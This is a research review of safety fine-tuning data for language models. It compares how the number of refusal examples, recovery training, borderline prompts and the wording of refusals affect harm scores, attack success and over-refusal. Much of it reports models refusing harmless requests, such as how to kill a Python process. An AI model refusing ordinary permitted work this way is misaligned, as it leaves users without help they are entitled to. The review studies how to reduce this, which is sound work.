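The argument for masking harmful text, which excludes it from the loss, rests more on how the loss function works than on experiments. Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on complete harmful answers made it unsafe, while fine-tuning it on masked harmful openings followed by refusals made it safer. But the second dataset added both the mask and the refusals, so the comparison can't show how much each contributed. Measuring the mask's effect would require training on the same openings and refusals without the mask, then comparing how often each model starts a harmful answer by itself and how often it recovers from one.

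## How much of each kind of example is needed, and what does it cost in over-refusal?

A safety dataset can contain too many refusals even if none of its text is harmful. Bianchi and colleagues showed this in 2023 by adding between 100 and 2,000 safety examples to the ordinary instructions used to fine-tune early LLaMA models. A few hundred examples, about 3% of the data, made the models much safer. With 2,000, the 7B model gave over-cautious responses to more than half of 50 harmless test prompts, which used phrases such as "kill weeds in my garden".

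General benchmarks did not reveal this. The model scored 30.2% on AlpacaEval with no safety data and 33.0% with 2,000 safety examples, a difference within the margin of error, and its scores on three multiple-choice tests barely changed. Bianchi and colleagues suspected that the data had too few harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones.

### Which safety examples do the work?

Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, measured the effect of quantity more finely. They fine-tuned LLaMA 2 7B on 20,000 ordinary Alpaca instructions plus 50 to 1,000 examples from Bianchi and colleagues' safety set. In some runs they chose the safety examples at random, and in others they used only refusals of harmful requests, spread evenly across types of harm.

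The harm score in the table runs from 0 to 4 and comes from an automatic judge that rated responses to 700 harmful requests. The attack success rate is measured on SALAD-Bench, a separate set of harmful requests with attacks added.

| Safety examples | Share of data | Harm score, random | Harm score, spread refusals | Attack success, random | Attack success, spread refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
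| 0 | 0% | 2.37 | 2.37 | About 58% | About 58% |
| 50 | 0.2% | 2.16 | 2.07 | 50.7% | 46.9% |
| 100 | 0.5% | 1.84 | 1.59 | 38.7% | 31.4% |
| 150 | 0.7% | 1.48 | 1.19 | 27.4% | 20.4% |
| 250 | 1.2% | 0.95 | 0.80 | 14.4% | 11.9% |
| 500 | 2.4% | 0.64 | 0.61 | 8.7% | 7.8% |
| 1,000 | 4.8% | 0.57 | 0.53 | 7.1% | 6.3% |

With random selection, the first 250 examples produced about four-fifths of the drop in the harm score. The last 500 lowered it very little, but over-refusal kept rising as the dataset grew.

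Careful selection helped most when there were few examples. A well-chosen set of 150 did about as well as 200 random ones would have, and with 500 the two methods did nearly equally well. Pham and colleagues' headline result is a 41% reduction in harmfulness from 0.05% more data, and the conference version, *How to Fine-Tune Safely on a Budget* (2025), repeats it. The 41% matches a run with 100 examples, which is 0.5% of 20,000, so the 0.05% seems to be too low by a factor of ten. That run was also lucky, since its method, which chose refusals by their similarity to known types of harm, scored 1.39 for harmfulness with 100 examples but 1.44 with 150. Random selection of 100 examples reduced harm by 22%.

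Pham and colleagues sorted the safety set into four types: refusals of harmful requests, safe answers to harmful requests, refusals of harmless requests, and answers to harmless requests. They then added 50 examples of one type at a time, and refusals of harmful requests reduced harm the most. The types differed in their requests as well as their responses, so this doesn't isolate the effect of refusing.

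The sorting also showed that the safety set contained over-refusals. In one record, the user asks the model to research Kentucky's laws on store robberies, and the model responds that robbery is a serious crime. Removing such records is sensible but wasn't enough to prevent over-refusal, which also rose with the number of added examples when all of them were refusals of harmful requests.

### Why refusals spread to harmless requests

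Lu and colleagues explain the spread by asking how one training step on a request $x$ changes the model's prediction for another request $x'$. For the first token $y$ of the response, the change is approximately

$$\Delta \log \pi(y \mid x') \approx -\eta\,A(x')\,K(x',x)\,G(x,y).$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, $G$ is the push that the training example applies, and $A$ converts changes in raw scores into changes in log probability. The important term is $K$, which measures how much the two requests depend on the same weights in the same way. If $K$ is large, teaching the model to refuse one request also teaches it to refuse the other.

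As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose a model starts with a 1% chance of refusing any request, and training raises the log-odds of refusing a harmful request by 5. Its chance of refusing that request rises to 60%. If training also raises the log-odds by 4 (80% as much) for a harmless request that resembles the harmful one, the chance of refusing it rises to 36%. If the increase is 1 (20% as much) for an ordinary request, the chance of refusing it rises to about 3%.

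Lu and colleagues estimated $K$ for 25 harmful requests, 25 harmless look-alikes and 25 ordinary requests. The similarity between harmful requests and look-alikes was high before safety training and stayed high throughout. That fits the results on quantity, since more refusal training would make the model more likely to refuse both.

### Recovery training needs examples of when to continue

Recovery data can make over-refusal much worse. In *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe*, the 70B model trained on refusals alone declined 18.8% of XSTest's harmless prompts. With DeRTa, which trains the model to switch to "sorry" at every position in a harmful response, it declined 64.0%.

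A model that can refuse at any point has many more opportunities to refuse by mistake. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that it has a 0.5% chance of breaking off at each token of a harmless answer. The chance that it breaks off somewhere in a 200-token answer is

$$1 - 0.995^{200} \approx 63\%.$$

A model that decides only at the first token, with the same 0.5% chance of refusing, would refuse one such request in 200. The chance at each token has to fall to 0.1% to bring the total for the 200-token answer down to 18%. A model that monitors its whole answer therefore needs a much lower chance of refusing at each token than a model that judges the request once, to keep the same overall refusal rate.

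DeRTa's training data did little to teach the model that alarming words can appear in harmless answers. Its ordinary instructions had complete answers, but few of them would have mentioned killing or weapons. The harmful responses did mention such things, and the model learned only to break them off. A model could fit both sets by stopping at alarming words. The early tokens of a harmful response are especially misleading, because "To kill a" could just as easily begin an answer about a Python process.

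Borderline examples, harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, show the model the same words in a context where it should continue. Every token of an answer is a correction, so a few hundred answers provide tens of thousands of corrections. When Yuan and colleagues added 200 examples from XSTest, about 0.3% of the data, over-refusal fell from 64.0% to 18.0%. The average success rate of six attacks rose from 8.8% to 13.2%, which is still far lower than with refusals alone.

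The low over-refusal figure is uncertain because the test used the remaining prompts from XSTest, which share the style of the added examples and may have been few in number. If all 200 added examples were harmless, only 50 of XSTest's 250 harmless prompts remained, so 18.0% would be nine refusals and the true rate could easily be from 10% to 31%. The result shows that a small number of borderline examples can reverse much of the over-refusal, but a separate test set would give a better estimate of how much.

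### Changing how a refusal begins

A developer can also reduce over-refusal by rewriting the refusals, without adding any requests. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) split each safe response into a stock statement, such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request", and an explanation of what is wrong with the request. They fine-tuned base models on 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 safety examples, changing only the form of the safe responses. The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B, including on OKTest, a second set of harmless prompts that contain alarming words.

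| Form of the safe response | Harmless XSTest prompts answered | Harmless OKTest prompts answered | Harmful AdvBench requests answered | Harmful MaliciousInstruct requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock statement, then explanation | 39% | 41% | 2% | 2% |
| Stock statement in the middle | 58% | 52% | 3% | 3% |
| Explanation, then stock statement | 60% | 54% | 2% | 4% |
| Stock statement only | 48% | 44% | 3% | 2% |
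| Explanation only | 71% | 60% | 2% | 6% |
| "Thank you for asking!", then explanation | 44% | 46% | 2% | 4% |
| One of 15 stock statements, then explanation | 55% | 55% | 2% | 2% |

Removing the stock statement raised the share of XSTest prompts answered from 39% to 71% but made the model slightly less safe. Mistral-7B showed a similar gain, from 49% to 75%, though it also answered 6% of the MaliciousInstruct requests, up from none. On four sets of jailbreak-style prompts, both models were about as safe without the statement as with it.

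The run with "Thank you for asking!" produced nearly as much over-refusal as the run with an apology, even though the phrase doesn't express refusal. In this data it appeared only before an explanation of why a request was wrong, so once a model had learned to write it after an alarming word, a refusal was in effect already set to follow. An explanation that begins "Counterfeiting money is illegal" has to refer to the particular request, so it is harder to produce from one alarming word.

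Naming the request in this way reduced over-refusal further. When every explanation named the request, Llama answered 80% of the XSTest prompts, compared with 66% when the explanations used phrases such as "this kind of behavior". It also answered slightly more harmful requests (4–5%, up from 2–3%).

In another experiment, Kim and Kim put the stock statement only on records whose request contained a chosen word. When the word was "shoot", the share of harmless "shoot" prompts that the model answered fell from 88% to 72%, while it answered most other prompts as before. The results for "drug", "kill" and "steal" were similar but smaller. The result for "money" was weaker, because the share of harmless money prompts answered fell from 60% to 42% even when the statement was put on a different word, and only a little further, to 36%, when the word was "money" itself. Each word had 50 test prompts,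 so some of these differences amount to a few responses.

Si, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Think Before Refusal*, put an explanation before each refusal. They fine-tuned 15 base models with 2 to 70 billion parameters on 1,800 ordinary instructions and 200 harmful requests, with and without the explanations. Llama-2-70B answered 64% of XSTest's harmless prompts without explanations and 96% with explanations written by GPT-4. With GPT-4's explanations, it still answered none of XSTest's harmful prompts and 1% of another harmful set. Explanations the models wrote themselves helped less.

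Part of the benefit doesn't require training. When Si and colleagues asked existing chat models to explain a request before answering it, the share of harmless prompts answered rose from 52% to 68% for Gemma-7B and from 86% to 94% for Llama-3-8B. These models could already tell many harmless requests from harmful ones if they wrote an explanation before deciding whether to refuse.

Si and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on data in which different shares of the safety records had an explanation. Over-refusal fell steadily as the share rose from zero to 100%, but intermediate shares could produce muddled answers. When asked how to kill a Python process, the model trained with explanations on half the records advised against it and suggested restarting the computer. The model trained with explanations on all of them described the request as a programming task and recommended the "kill"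 command.

These findings are directly relevant to DeRTa, whose second loss repeats one stock word at thousands of positions. Recoveries that begin with a statement of what is wrong with the model's text so far might cause less over-refusal. That is a guess, because Si and colleagues, like Kim and Kim, trained only on responses that were safe from the start.

### Separating the requests before teaching refusal

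If a model over-refuses because it treats harmful and borderline requests alike, another remedy is to train it to distinguish them before safety fine-tuning. In contrastive refinement, Lu and colleagues first train on 500 harmful requests and 250 borderline ones from XSTest, with no target responses. The loss makes the model's internal activations more similar for requests of the same kind and less similar for requests of different kinds. They then do ordinary safety fine-tuning on 20,000 instructions and 1,000 harmful requests with refusals.

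They compared this with fine-tuning alone and with adding XSTest's borderline prompts to the fine-tuning data. OR-Bench is a large set of borderline prompts that none of the models trained on.

| Model and training | OR-Bench prompts answered | Safe responses to harmful requests | Win rate against fine-tuning alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuning alone | 34% | 95% | 50.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, borderline prompts added | 53% | 95% | 49.9% |
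| Qwen2.5-7B, contrastive stage first | 71% | 94% | 45.8% |
| LLaMA-3-8B, fine-tuning alone | 59% | 93% | 50.0% |
| LLaMA-3-8B, borderline prompts added | 59% | 91% | 49.7% |
| LLaMA-3-8B, contrastive stage first | 85% | 91% | 46.0% |

The contrastive stage reduced over-refusal much more than adding the prompts did, and safety was similar. But the quality of ordinary answers fell, as measured by win rate, and LLaMA-3-8B also lost 5 or 6 points on two of five knowledge tests. The contrastive models also had an extra training stage and 500 more harmful requests, so the comparison doesn't show that it is always better to use borderline data on activations.

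Adding borderline prompts to the fine-tuning data helped LLaMA-3-8B surprisingly little. Even on XSTest, where the test prompts overlapped with the training data, the share of prompts it answered rose only from 79% to 84%. Yuan and colleagues got a far larger improvement from the same source, but their model initially refused 64% of the prompts, so it had much more room to improve.

### Mixtures across studies

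The arrows in this table go from each study's comparison model to the model trained on the mixture described. Data percentages are shares of records, not tokens.

| Study and change | Safety data | With an unsafe beginning | Borderline harmless requests | Successful attacks or harmful responses | Harmless look-alikes refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bianchi and colleagues: safety examples added | 2,000 records | None | None added | Lower harm scores | Over 50% afterwards |
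| Pham and colleagues: random safety examples added | 2.4% | None | None added | About 58% → 8.7% | Rose with quantity |
| Yuan and colleagues: refusals → DeRTa | 4.8% | Nearly all | None added | 70.6% → 8.8% | 18.8% → 64.0% |
| Yuan and colleagues: DeRTa → borderline examples added | 4.7% | Nearly all | 0.3% | 8.8% → 13.2% | 64.0% → 18.0% |
| Kim and Kim, Llama: stock opening removed | 20% | None | None added | 2% → 6% | 61% → 29% |
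| Si and colleagues, 70B: explanation before refusal | 10% | None | None added | 1% → 1% | 36% → 4% |
| Lu and colleagues, LLaMA: contrastive stage added | 4.8% | None | 250, in the earlier stage | 7% → 9% | 41% → 15% |
| Gupta and colleagues, 8B: look-alikes added to a random half | 50% | None | 50% | 3.1% → 7.9% | 78.6% → 30.0% |
| Peng and colleagues, 8B: flawed reasoning added | 20% | Half | 20% | 20.8% → 1.3% | 22.0% → 8.1% |

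Averaging these rows into a recipe would be a mistake, because they don't show whether a model needs a certain number of refusals or a certain proportion. Kim and Kim used 256 safety records and Pham and colleagues used 250, but these made up 20% of Kim and Kim's data and 1.2% of Pham and colleagues'. None of these studies held the safety records fixed and varied the amount of ordinary data, which Pham and colleagues list among their limitations.

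The amount of safety data needed also depends on the model's earlier training. In Pham and colleagues' tests, the base version of Llama 3 had a harm score of 1.80 after fine-tuning with 100 random safety examples, while the instruction-tuned version had a score of 0.83. A mixture that is barely enough for a base model could make a chat model refuse too much.

The percentages in the last two columns also measure different things from row to row. Some attacks were plain harmful requests and others were jailbreaks or prefills. Lu and colleagues detected refusals by searching for stock phrases, which could miss an explanation that declines without apologising. Kim and Kim used a model as the judge and counted partial or overly cautious answers as refusals.

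The ratio of examples can matter less than the responses in them. Kim and Kim cut refusals of harmless prompts by more than half by changing the responses, while keeping the number of records of each kind the same. Gupta and colleagues added one borderline request for every harmful request, and Yuan and colleagues added one for every 15, but both teams' models still refused a substantial share of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Peng and colleagues varied the share of unsafe beginnings, but no study in the table varied both that share and the number of borderline requests. A developer choosing a mixture would have to vary both on their own model and measure attack success and over-refusal at each setting, using borderline prompts from a different source than the training data.
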